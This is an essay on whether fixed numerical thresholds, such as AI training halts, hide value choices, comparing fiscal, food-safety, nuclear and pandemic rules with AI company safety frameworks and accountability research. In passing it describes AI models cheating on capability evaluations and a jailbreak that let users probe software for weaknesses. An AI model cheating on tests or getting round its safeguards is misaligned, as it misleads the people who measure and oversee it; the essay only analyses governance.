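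The 3 percent deficit limit still has not changed. Governments have rewritten the procedures around it several times, most recently in 2024, but replacing the number requires every member state to agree. The arithmetic behind it no longer holds. Buti and Gaspar put recent growth at around 3 percent. At that rate, a country would have to keep its deficit to 1.8 percent to hold its debt at 60 percent, and a deficit of 3 percent would stabilise debt at about 100 percent.

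The 3 percent limit has also become stricter than intended. Buti and Gaspar explain that it began as a reference value for spotting "gross errors", with room for judgement, and that the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 turned it into a hard ceiling. They still think such numbers are useful because they give public debate a focal point and a basis for holding policymakers to account. The limit has given debate a focal point, since critics know which number to attack. But Danish, French and Irish voters could only accept or reject the treaty as a whole, whereas the Swiss voted on their debt brake by itself.

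### One in a million

American regulators often treat a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as too small to worry about. The number grew out of a law that seemed to rule out such judgements. In 1958, Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned any amount of a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. Four years later, it exempted livestock drugs as long as inspectors could find no residue in the meat.

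Chemists then got better at finding residues. A drug that had passed one year could fail the next, even though people were eating no more of it than before, so the Food and Drug Administration had to decide how small a residue counted as none. In 1961 the statisticians Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan had suggested that a risk of one in 100 million might count as "virtual safety", presenting this as one arbitrary definition among others. The agency proposed their number in 1973 but, after taking comments, adopted one in a million in 1977, a limit a hundred times looser.

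If all of the roughly 220 million people then in the United States had faced the maximum permitted risk for their whole lives, the stricter limit would have meant about two extra cancers and the looser one about 220. Toxicologists could not say whether those cancers mattered more than the cost of meat to consumers and the cost of lost drugs to farmers.

The agency's opponents found such figures useful. In 1986 it approved two cosmetic dyes that caused cancer in animals, judging the risk to people trivial. It estimated that risk at no more than one in nine million for one dye and one in 19 billion for the other. The campaign group Public Citizen sued. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted that the risks were tiny but held that Congress had allowed no exception for them. If the agency had simply declared the dyes safe, its critics would have had to dispute the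 toxicology. Because it had stated how much risk it was accepting, they could argue instead that the law permitted none.

In the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to consider tighter limits on toxic air pollution when the risk to the most exposed person exceeds one in a million. In 1996, after another court had applied the Delaney Clause strictly to pesticides, Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause, openly accepting a small risk where it had previously accepted none.

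The target has been stated, fought over and changed, but very few people outside the agencies and the affected industries argue about the method used to estimate risk at low doses. As in Wagner's formaldehyde example, the choice of curve for that estimate can change the permitted exposure far more than a tenfold change in the target would.

### The nuclear safety goals of 1986

The American nuclear industry had no numerical safety target in its first decades. Officials judged whether a plant posed "undue risk" without directly addressing how safe was safe enough, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They also did not quantify the risk they were implicitly accepting, and had no method for doing so until 1975.

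For twenty years, officials had been deciding what chance of a meltdown was acceptable without setting a number, and the public could not have found out what chance they accepted. Critics of formulas sometimes overlook such earlier decisions and write as though setting a number introduces the value choice.

That changed after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A presidential commission told the NRC to state its safety objectives more clearly. The following year the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts, put forward a trial set of goals. The NRC's history calls setting such criteria a "predominantly social and political task", and the panel's proposals show why:

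- For every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, a reactor should cause no more than 10 delayed deaths from cancer, and preferably fewer than two. Pollution from a coal plant with the same output would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people.
- A plant that met the other limits should still pay for further safety measures, up to $1 million for each delayed cancer death avoided and $5 million for each early death.
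- Early deaths in a large accident should count for more than the same number spread over many small ones, with a "risk aversion" coefficient of 1.2.

If the coefficient is an exponent, as is usual in such formulas, an accident that killed 1,000 people at once would count as roughly 4,000 deaths. Because the panel gave exact figures, someone could object that this is too high, or ask why a death this year should count five times as much as a death from cancer in twenty years.

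The NRC's history describes rival numerical proposals from the Atomic Industrial Forum, the Electric Power Research Institute and the General Atomic Company, which suggests that industry was best placed to respond with figures of its own. The NRC held workshops in 1981 and published a draft for comment in 1982. An early draft gave the commission's "preliminary views" on acceptable risk and on how to trade safety against cost. In 1983 the commission adopted a version for a two-year trial.

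The final statement came in June 1986, two months after Chernobyl. Under it, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported, cancer deaths from reactor operations should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes. About two Americans in a thousand die of cancer each year, so the limit is about two deaths per million people a year.

Consultation does not seem to have changed that figure, which was already in the 1982 draft. It seems to have affected the provisions around it, which changed while people were commenting. The 1983 version included a limit on how often reactor cores might melt and a price for each unit of radiation exposure avoided. The commission left both out of its 1986 goals, although it later adopted the core damage figure of one in 10,000 per reactor per year as a supporting objective.

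Stating that figure per reactor makes it look smaller than it is. With 100 reactors running for 20 years, each exactly at the goal, the chance of at least one damaged core is

*1 − (1 − 0.0001)^2,000 ≈ 18 percent*

A citizen might well accept one in 10,000 and balk at 18 percent. Most people would not think to calculate the second figure, though the NRC did not hide it from anyone who could. The same would be true of an AI limit stated per training run.

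As with the 3 percent limit, people also came to treat the goals as firm boundaries, though they were meant as guides. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a staff paper that recommended revisions, notes that the 1986 statement was not a regulation, although it influenced several regulatory decisions. Yet *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) says that the NRC requires operators to show that they stay below one in 10,000. This should worry anyone who proposes a provisional threshold for AI, as MIRI does, because a treaty could adopt the number without the caveat that it is provisional.

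### Germany's emergency brake

Germany's "federal emergency brake" is the closest of the four rules to a formula-based AI halt. It applied automatically, was meant to prevent a catastrophe, and placed heavy burdens on people who had done nothing wrong.

The metric was the seven-day incidence, the number of new infections recorded in a district over a week per 100,000 residents. In March 2021 the federal government and the states agreed to tighten restrictions wherever it passed 100, but some states applied the agreement loosely. Parliament then wrote the trigger into federal law. According to *'Situation of Extreme Danger'*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the restrictions took effect two days after a district had exceeded the threshold for three days in a row.

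| Seven-day incidence | Main restrictions |
|---|---|
| Above 100 | Curfew from 10 p.m., a household could meet only one other person, most shops by appointment only, schools in alternating shifts |
| Above 150 | Most non-essential shops closed except for collecting orders |
| Above 165 | Most classroom teaching stopped |

The condition for lifting restrictions was also numerical. Once a district had stayed below a threshold for five working days in a row, the restrictions tied to that threshold ended two days later. The scheme expired on 30 June 2021.

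The Bundestag passed the law on 21 April by 342 votes to 250, with 64 abstentions. The government's draft had the curfew starting at 9 p.m. and schools closing at an incidence of 200. Members of parliament gave adults an extra hour in the evening and lowered the incidence at which schools had to close. Both changes were political decisions about whose freedom mattered most, and elected representatives made them in public.

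The fiercest technical dispute was over using a single metric. Suppose 500 people catch the virus in one week in a district of 200,000. If tests find 30 percent of them, the authorities record 150 cases, an incidence of 75 per 100,000, and impose no curfew. If a neighbouring district with the same population and number of infections tests more and finds half of them, it records 250 cases, an incidence of 125, and its residents get a curfew. The formula would penalise the district that tested more, much as METR's standard method lowers the score of a model that cheats more.

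Critics wanted lawmakers to consider hospital beds, vaccinations and the amount of testing as well as infections. Supporters replied that infections rise before hospitals fill, so a rule based on full wards would take effect too late. The dispute is partly about which indicator gives the best warning, which is a factual question, and partly about what the brake was for. Someone concerned only with whether hospitals could cope would prefer to count patients, while someone who also wanted to spare young people from long illnesses had a reason to count infections.

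The statute set out only part of the value choice. Lawmakers named the protection of life and health, and a working hospital system, as their aims, but the statute contained no estimate of how a trigger of 100 would differ from one of 50 in deaths or missed school days.

Opponents went to court almost at once. On 5 May the Federal Constitutional Court refused to suspend the curfew, but stressed that it had not yet decided whether the curfew was constitutional (*Applications for a preliminary injunction against night curfews*, 2021). The complainants represented by the civil liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte included members of parliament from the Greens, the Free Democrats, the Left and the Social Democrats, a party in the government that had proposed the law.

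The main ruling came in November, five months after the brake had expired. In *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court held that pandemic restrictions must meet the ordinary constitutional standards "in every respect", and found that these restrictions had met them. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte complained that the court stressed the legislature's wide latitude at almost every step, but took some comfort from its insistence on strict requirements for curfews.

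In September 2021, with many adults vaccinated, parliament changed the main metric for later restrictions to hospital admissions. Lex-Atlas: Covid-19 reports that by the time the court ruled, incidence in some regions had passed 1,000, ten times the old trigger, and politicians were still avoiding another national lockdown. Without its expiry date, the brake would have shut those regions automatically, using a threshold chosen for a mostly unvaccinated population.

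### The four rules compared

| Rule | Did its makers state the value choices? | Did outsiders contest it? | Did it change as a result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU deficit limit | Hardly, though they claimed no scientific basis | Yes, economists and governments | The enforcement did, the number did not |
| One-in-a-million risk | The target yes, the method much less | Yes, in court and in Congress | Yes, in both directions |
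| Nuclear safety goals | Yes, in unusual detail | Yes, with industry prominent | The central figure did not, other parts did |
| German emergency brake | The aims yes, the trade-off no | Yes, in parliament and in court | Yes, before the vote and after expiry |

In all four cases, the headline number was the easiest part of the rule to find and attack. The concealed choices were mostly in the unit, the curve or the way of counting cases. Critics of AI halts would therefore do better to ask how officials count operations, or which harness they use, than to object that the law contains a number.

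Attention alone was not enough to change a number. The deficit limit has probably drawn more criticism than the other three combined, but it remains the same because any one government can block a change. The German trigger lasted ten weeks because parliament had to vote again to keep it.

The emergency brake alone disproves the claim that a fixed number always shuts down argument. But all four cases are famous partly because people fought over them, so they cannot show how often numbers conceal value choices. A threshold that hid its value choices perfectly would have left no lawsuits or objections from economists to study.

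These cases also provide little evidence of what would have happened without a number. The nuclear case comes closest, since the same industry went from unquantified judgement to published goals and the public learned more afterwards. But the Three Mile Island accident happened in between, and it might have forced more openness whatever form the policy took.

A German shopkeeper knew that the brake had closed her shop, but a patient whose medicine arrives five years late because of an AI training halt may never know that it could have come sooner, so she is less likely to sue. The companies stopped by an AI threshold would be the most able to contest it.

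### Why officials reach for numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials adopt strict quantitative rules mainly when outsiders do not trust them, and that experts who are secure in their position prefer to rely on judgement. His argument would explain why numbers and public argument so often occur together.

His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. From 1936 a federal law required the benefits of flood-control projects to exceed their costs. When few powerful groups objected to its projects, the Corps could estimate benefits fairly loosely. Then railways, electricity companies and rival government agencies began to challenge its figures, and it needed methods it could defend against hostile scrutiny. Standardised cost-benefit analysis developed largely out of these disputes.

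Porter contrasts the Corps with French state engineers, who also calculated costs and benefits. The French engineers belonged to a prestigious elite, so they could depart from the calculation when they thought best. In Victorian Britain, actuaries resisted attempts in Parliament to reduce their work to fixed rules. They insisted that a sound insurance company depended on the judgement of gentlemen like themselves.

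This makes it harder to say that numbers only conceal choices. The engineers who calculated most rigidly faced the most scrutiny from critics, and they calculated that way so the critics could check their work. In Porter's account, officials often use numbers as a concession when people no longer accept their word.

Fixed numbers can still conceal choices. Porter also writes that "quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide", which fits Burnham's argument. An official under attack has good reason to choose a number that looks impersonal, and critics who check her arithmetic may not notice what she left out of it.

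Distrust explains much about the four rules. Buti and Gaspar say that the European countries wanted objective criteria so that they would all be treated equally, which matters most when none of them trusts the others to be fair. The NRC wrote its goals after an accident had damaged its reputation. German federal politicians no longer trusted the states to apply a brake they had already agreed to. Mitterrand fits less well, because he had plenty of authority and seems to have wanted a number mainly to avoid saying no in his own name.

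An AI treaty between the United States and China would be an extreme case, because neither government would let the other's officials use their own judgement to decide that its leading company must stop. Both might accept a limit of 10^24 operations because each could check the other's count, though the limit could still be set at the wrong level. A critic who prefers deliberation to a formula has to explain why the two rivals would trust the people deliberating.

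### AI companies mostly avoid stating a limit

In other dangerous industries, governments usually decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to show that they stay within it. Behrens and Özcan found this pattern in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, but found that advanced AI companies mostly set their own terms, in documents that loosely describe a dangerous condition and a response to it.

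*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0 percent means that a framework does not mention the matter, and 100 percent means that it could hardly be better. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two more checked it for consistency. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk.

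The overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, so low scores were to be expected. But higher scores were already feasible, since a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

No company scored as high as 25 percent on risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. Meta scored highest at 22 percent, followed by OpenAI at 16 and xAI at 13. No company stated its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, and none documented how it set one. Almost none had sought outside guidance or public input.

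OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company does not say what chance of such a harm it would accept. For a harm that would kill 5,000 people, a 1 percent chance means 50 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance means 0.005. Both are compatible with OpenAI's document. xAI gives a lower figure for misuse, more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage, but does not specify a tolerance for losing control of a model. Other companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which refers to real help a model gives an attacker, without saying how much help is meaningful.

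Some frameworks contain precise numbers. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is a generational advance, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. Readers can see exactly what to measure, but not why the danger outweighs the benefits at a fivefold acceleration and not at a threefold one. Of the four older rules, the deficit limit is the most similar to this threshold.

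The value choices in these frameworks are mostly hidden by adjectives, not by numbers as critics of depoliticization would expect. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with no stated risk tolerance still sets one implicitly when it decides which safeguards are good enough, and that outsiders then have great difficulty examining that tolerance. Nuclear regulators were in the same position before 1979.

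The assessment covers only what companies wrote, and their practice may be better or worse. It checks whether a commitment exists without judging its quality. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that ranked third of the twelve. The scores describe documents from 2025. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues mention this change but do not rescore the company.

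The ranking of AI companies also contains a value choice. It gives equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process, which puts Anthropic just ahead of OpenAI, by 34 percent to 33. Someone who thought risk analysis, which includes risk tolerance, deserved double weight would reverse the order, with OpenAI at about 32.2 percent and Anthropic at 31.6. Anyone can work this out, because the ranking was published with its scores, its weights and the reasons for them.

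Published numbers also help outsiders notice when a company changes its commitments. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which scored above those thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may have good reasons to revise a commitment, and that a weaker document does not prove weaker practice. Still, outsiders could see the change, and they would have had nothing to compare with Grok 4's results if the draft had promised only to act on "meaningful" risks.

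## Whether anyone answers for an automatic halt

A published threshold lets people see what a government or company has decided. But when the threshold stops a harmless training run or lets a dangerous one through, they may still have nobody to question.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a professional body. Consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum can leave others to impose them. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish anyone but still get mistakes put right.

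By this definition, publishing a test result is not accountability, because no particular forum has to examine it. Consulting people beforehand, for example by having a citizens' assembly help choose a threshold, is not accountability either, because the duty to answer concerns what an actor has already done.

### Who would have to explain a halt

The imaginary law halts a model's training once its 50 percent time horizon reaches 40 hours. Testers leave a model's cheating attempts out of the count and report a horizon of 71 hours, so the regulator orders the developer to stop. A year later, better tests show that the model can handle tasks of only about 11 hours without cheating. The developer has lost a year's work, and a congressional committee wants to know why.

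| Whom the committee could question | What it might ask | A likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| The legislators who wrote the rule | Why did you choose 40 hours, and why this test? | We followed the best advice we had |
| The testers | Why didn't you count cheating as failure? | The law did not tell us how to count it, and we published our method |
| The regulator who ordered the halt | Why did you stop a harmless model? | The score was above 40, so I had no choice |

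All three replies could be true. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, because so many people contribute to a policy that outsiders can hardly work out who is responsible for what. He describes the result as "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", since committee members often leave before anyone carries out their decisions or it becomes obvious that the decisions worked badly.

Discretionary halts also involve many people, since scientists advise, officials draft the order and a minister signs it. But the minister cannot say that she had no choice. In many governments she also answers to parliament for everything her department did, and deals with her subordinates' mistakes internally. A law could create the same duty for an automatic halt by naming an official who must answer for the measurement, even if someone else carried it out.

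The regulator's defence works better in politics than in court. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts judge conduct against detailed standards, and a formula is an unusually detailed standard. A judge could check whether the testers followed the prescribed method and whether the score was above 40. If the law instead let the regulator stop any model she considered unacceptably dangerous, the company would have more trouble proving her wrong. A formula therefore makes it easier to tell whether the regulator obeyed the law, but she no longer has to defend the decision to stop that particular model.

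Legislators are the obvious people to answer for an automatic halt. Some of those who voted for the law requiring it will have left office, but their successors can repeal it, so keeping it is also a decision that voters can ask them to explain. This accountability is weaker under a treaty that gives foreign governments a veto over changes.

Who holds the testers to account is less clear. In this example, their decision about cheating mattered more than anything the regulator did, yet they might work for a private organisation that voters have never heard of. Other researchers could criticise them, but AI evaluators have no equivalent of the disciplinary tribunals that can end a doctor's career. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by specifying how to count cheating and giving public auditors the power to inspect the tests. Testers would then be accountable for following the method and lawmakers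 for choosing it.

### Experiments on shifting blame

Burnham's claim that rules let ministers off-load responsibility is partly psychological, since it depends on whom the public blames. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested a version of it on students in Zurich. Each group of four students divided 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. One student, the dictator, could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair split that gave 9 each to himself and a second student and 1 each to the other two, the receivers. He could also let the second student choose between the two splits.

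Afterwards, one of the receivers could give up a point to take up to seven points from the others. The receivers had to state in advance how they would punish each possible choice. In a second version with different students, the dictator could delegate to a computerised die instead of a person. Everyone knew the die would choose the unfair split 40 percent of the time. The first version had 144 participants and the second had 132.

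| Who made the unfair choice | Average points taken from the dictator | Average points taken from the second student |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator, when he could have delegated to a person | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Second student, after the dictator delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Dictator, when he could have delegated to the die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Die, after the dictator delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Dictators who delegated to a person escaped about 70 percent of the punishment for an unfair result, while those who delegated to the die escaped about 36 percent. When the dictator made the unfair choice, the dictator and the second student lost 5.0 points between them. When the second student made it, they lost about 5.3, so the receivers had moved the punishment from one person to the other without reducing it. When the die made it, they lost only about 3.7, so about a quarter of the punishment had disappeared.

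This partly supports the claim that nobody answers for an automatic decision, although the dictator who used the die still lost far more than the second student. Dictators also seem to have delegated partly to avoid punishment, since 56 percent passed the choice to the second student when receivers could punish, but only 17 percent did when receivers could not.

Bartling and Fischbacher propose a way to calculate how much responsibility each person bears for a bad outcome. They look at how much each person's decision raised the probability of that outcome:

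*one person's share = the increase that person caused ÷ the sum of the increases that everyone caused*

Suppose a harmless training run starts with a 5 percent chance of being halted. A legislature adopts a threshold that raises the chance to 30 percent. Testers then choose a scoring method that puts the model over the threshold, making the halt certain. The legislature caused 25 points of the increase and the testers caused 70, so the legislature bears about 26 percent of the responsibility and the testers about 74 percent. The regulator who signs the order bears none, because her signature did not change the probability. These shares do not depend on whether anyone acted reasonably, so testers who chose the best available method would get the same share as careless ones.

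The game differs from a halt in two important ways. The unfair choice made the dictator richer, whereas a legislator may vote for a halt to protect people. The receivers also knew exactly who had made each decision, which voters rarely do.

James, Jilke and colleagues (2016), in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, studied a more ordinary political failure, badly maintained streets. They asked 1,000 people in England to imagine living in a place called Normaltown, showed them photographs of streets in poor repair, and randomly divided them into four groups of 250. One group learned nothing about who ran street maintenance. The second read that local politicians managed it from day to day, the third that a unit within the local government did, and the fourth that a private company did. Everyone then rated how much they blamed the politicians, from 0 to 100.

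Politicians received an average blame score of 80.6 when they managed the work themselves, and 4.2 points less when the government unit did. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction was 0.5 to 7.8 points, so the true effect could be quite small. Blame was 2.7 points lower with a private company in charge than with politicians, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among people who had read nothing about the arrangements, the average was 75.4, slightly lower than in either group that had read about delegation. Politicians might therefore receive less blame if they say nothing about who manages the streets than if they point to a delegate.

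Later findings are mixed. Walker, James and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*, repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in the original Western setting, Hong Kong and South Korea. This time, contracting out to a private company reduced blame, though the effects were typically weaker in East Asia. Marvel and Girth (2016), in *Citizen Attributions of Blame in Third-Party Governance*, found mixed support for the idea that politicians attract less blame when a contractor provides a service or when more steps separate them from the provider. *Decoding blame and accountability in hierarchical cross-sector collaboration* reports a survey experiment in which people tended to blame those higher up in a joint project as well as the organisation that had directly failed. Explaining each organisation's role did not correct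 people's mistakes in assigning blame.

None of these experiments measured how people respond to an AI halt. The die comes closest to a formula, but a legislature can choose a threshold knowing roughly which companies it will affect, so voters may be less forgiving than the students were. The experiments also measured blame, which is only part of accountability. The receivers in Zurich could punish the dictator but could not ask him to explain himself.

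### The automatic budget cuts of 2013

Voters have had a chance to assign blame for a formula. On 1 March 2013, the United States began automatic cuts to federal spending, known as the sequester. Congress had created them in the Budget Control Act of 2011, which also set up a committee of six Democrats and six Republicans to propose ways of reducing future deficits. The cuts would take effect if Congress then failed to enact at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. They were meant to be unpleasant enough to make both parties compromise, but the committee failed to agree.

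The Act specified the calculation. Officials subtracted 18 percent from the $1.2 trillion, because the government would pay less interest if it borrowed less, and spread the rest over nine years:

*$1.2 trillion × 0.82 ÷ 9 ≈ $109 billion a year*

Half of the cuts were to come from defence and half from other spending. The law exempted Social Security and some other programmes, and capped the cut to Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, at 2 percent. Congress later delayed the start by two months and reduced the first year's cut to about $85 billion. President Obama had to sign the order, but he could not change the total. Agencies generally had to cut each affected programme by the same percentage, however useful it was.

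The automatic cuts gave both parties a formula to blame, and both tried to avoid responsibility. Republican leaders said the White House had come up with the idea, and Obama said Republicans had refused to replace the cuts with a plan that also raised taxes. In a February 2013 poll by the Pew Research Center and USA Today, 49 percent of respondents said Republicans in Congress would be more to blame if the two sides failed to reach a deal, and 31 percent named Obama. Although the law made the cuts automatic, most respondents blamed politicians, who could still prevent them.

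The consequences for those politicians are harder to identify. Republicans got more of the blame in the poll but gained seats in both chambers at the next congressional elections, in 2014. Voters had many other things to consider by then, so the result does not mean they approved of the cuts, and it shows that a general election is a poor way to judge a single rule.

Some people also got relief much faster than others. In April 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration began giving air traffic controllers unpaid days off, which delayed flights. Within a week, both chambers of Congress had voted to let the agency move up to $253 million from elsewhere in its budget. Head Start, a preschool programme for poor children, lost about 57,000 places and got no comparable relief that year. Air travellers could see what had delayed them, and many knew how to complain.

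In December 2013, Congress raised the spending limits by $45 billion for 2014 and $18 billion for 2015, and it raised later limits in further deals. Senator Patty Murray and Representative Paul Ryan negotiated the first deal and defended it publicly. The cuts had taken effect by formula, but politicians had to decide publicly to change them. An AI halt could work the same way if lawmakers kept the power to relax it.

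### Discretion in 2026

An official with discretion may do little to weigh the evidence, explain her decision or take responsibility for it. Critics of automatic rules often have in mind an official who does all three.

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came three days after launch, according to Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against dangerous requests, and Anthropic restricted Mythos to vetted partners. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

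When the US government forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced models, it halted access and not training, but the case shows what a discretionary decision about frontier AI can look like. According to Siddiqui's *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI models* (2026), the government cited its national security powers and initially provided little documentation. It was concerned about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that let users search software for weaknesses. Anthropic replied that the problem was minor and also affected competitors' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The company also said that it had received the evidence only orally and that a demonstration had revealed only small, already known flaws (am.ee, *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, 2026).

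These early reports relied heavily on Anthropic's own account, so they are a poor basis for deciding who was right about the jailbreak, but they do show how little information the public had. If the order was as Anthropic described it, a government had withdrawn two products worldwide while the company it was regulating did most of the explaining. Anthropic could at least argue with officials, but its customers abroad could not. A British minister, Kanishka Narayan, could only point out that the suspension also affected people in the United Kingdom.

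Anthropic also argued that the same standard could stop every new model release in the industry. A rule published beforehand would have forced the government to address that objection by stating how serious a jailbreak must be and applying the same test to GPT-5.5. But a rule written in 2025 might have missed this kind of jailbreak. Discretion lets officials respond to dangers that nobody anticipated, and they can still publish their reasons.

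Companies' own decisions are easier to attribute, but outsiders have even less power over them. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026, readers could compare the old policy with the new one. Employees could object and customers could leave, but no regulator or court was responsible for deciding whether the change was justified. Bovens notes that interest groups and the public often lack the power to pass judgement and impose penalties on those who answer to them. A company can publish good reasons for abandoning a commitment, but it doesn't have to persuade anyone outside the company.

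Anthropic's delay in November had a clearer explanation because people knew that Amodei spoke for the decision and was waiting for progress on security. But the company would judge that progress itself. If it resumed training too early, critics could quote Amodei's earlier statements but couldn't make him stop.

A legislature comparing these decisions with an automatic halt should therefore not assume that discretion brings accountability. Whichever kind of halt it chooses, somebody has to create a duty to explain and give a forum the power to respond. Otherwise, people may know whom to blame for a discretionary halt but have very little information about it, while an automatic halt leaves them with a precise number that nobody defends.

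### Thresholds that inform a decision

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung take a position between an automatic rule and open-ended judgement. They argue that risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI but not determine them, mainly because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They would have companies rely mostly on capability thresholds, which are easier to test, and use risk thresholds to help set them. If risk estimates improved, risk thresholds could play a larger part.

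Under this approach, a company whose model exceeded a risk threshold might have to tell its board or a regulator, which could then have the power to veto the project. Alternatively, the company might need permission to continue, or might have to test the model more thoroughly, perhaps using outsiders. In each case, a person would consider the risk estimate along with other evidence. A regulator who let the project continue could not claim that the formula had made the decision, and a parliament could ask her to defend it.

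The approach also brings back a problem that thresholds are meant to solve. Koessler and colleagues say that once companies have a risk estimate, they have strong incentives to argue that the risk is acceptable. Fixing the limit in advance prevents them from choosing a more convenient one later. If the limit is only one consideration, they can still argue that a risk above it is acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues would let a company consider, among other things, whether a competitor will soon release a similar model and how much legal or reputational risk the company is willing to take. The company could also leave a capability threshold unchanged when an estimate showed that it permitted too much risk, because the capability was very useful or there was good reason to distrust the estimate. Any of these might be a sensible reason to continue, but a company would also use them to justify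 continuing after it had spent billions of dollars on a model, when Kydland and Prescott's analysis suggests that the temptation to continue is greatest.

Making the threshold binding would not remove that temptation, and Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that it would give companies more reason to produce a low estimate in the first place. As one safeguard, they suggest dividing a dangerous scenario into steps and asking different people to assess each one. For a biological attack, the steps might be forming the plan, acquiring the material, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it.

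This makes it harder for one person to steer the final figure, but it does not protect against a bias that all the assessors share. Suppose the probability of an attack is the product of the probabilities of the five steps, and every assessor makes her figure a fifth too low. The final estimate is then

*0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33*

or about a third of what it should be. Each assessor has shaded her answer only slightly, yet the company may end up below the threshold. Assessors who work for someone other than the company would help, provided that they do not depend on it for future business.

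A law could keep some of the benefit of a fixed limit and still leave the final decision to a person. The halt would be automatic when a model crosses the threshold, but a named official could lift it as long as she publishes her reasons and answers questions from a legislative committee. The company would have to persuade her to make an exception, which she would then have to defend to people who could overrule or dismiss her. Judges could also review her decision, much as Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the emergency brake. People could still find convenient reasons after the fact, but those reasons would be public and someone would have the power to reject them.

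The official would probably be too cautious about lifting a halt. If she lifted one and disaster followed, everyone would know she had made the decision. An unnecessary halt that she left in place would attract much less attention. Supporters of a strict halt may welcome that caution, but people who think the downsides of a halt matter more would want her to explain at regular intervals why training is still stopped. That requirement would make the blame she risks for each mistake somewhat more equal.

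Accountability of this kind works best for mistakes that people survive and can still correct. Bovens points out that officials often behave better because they expect to answer for their conduct later, even if nobody penalises them. That incentive is much weaker for a catastrophe that would leave no parliament or court to hold a hearing. People who think such a catastrophe is likely therefore have a strong reason to limit the official's power to lift the halt, but those who think it very unlikely would see the same limit as preventing the person best placed to correct a damaging mistake from doing so.

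## Who sets the threshold and whether the public can reopen it

An official who answers for a halt can explain how she applied the threshold, but she did not choose it. AI developers, expert bodies, legislatures, governments negotiating a treaty, and randomly selected citizens all have some claim to set it. They would probably pick different numbers, and the public would find it much harder to change the number later under some of them than under others.

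### Companies and experts

Developers set most of today's thresholds, and they have an advantage because their engineers can watch a model's abilities develop during training and stop a run the same day. A parliament might need months to learn what those engineers already know.

The companies that set the thresholds also profit from continuing. Sam Altman recently said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's agency. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Most company safety frameworks leave risk tolerance unstated. Altman was more open about his, but he did not say how many bad things he meant or whom they would happen to.

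Competition weakens even a sincere company's limits. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to let it relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. The least careful company could then set the limit for the others. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), nine of the twelve leading companies have thresholds for extra caution but share no benchmark, so outsiders cannot easily tell whose are strictest.

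A joint industry body could fix that, and Austin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building one. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI is modelled on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, but unlike that body, which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises, it would have no supervisor. Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, argued in September 2026 that companies should not be the only ones "deciding how much risk our societies should accept". She would prefer the government itself to call for the slowdown and create an independent regulator with its own experts.

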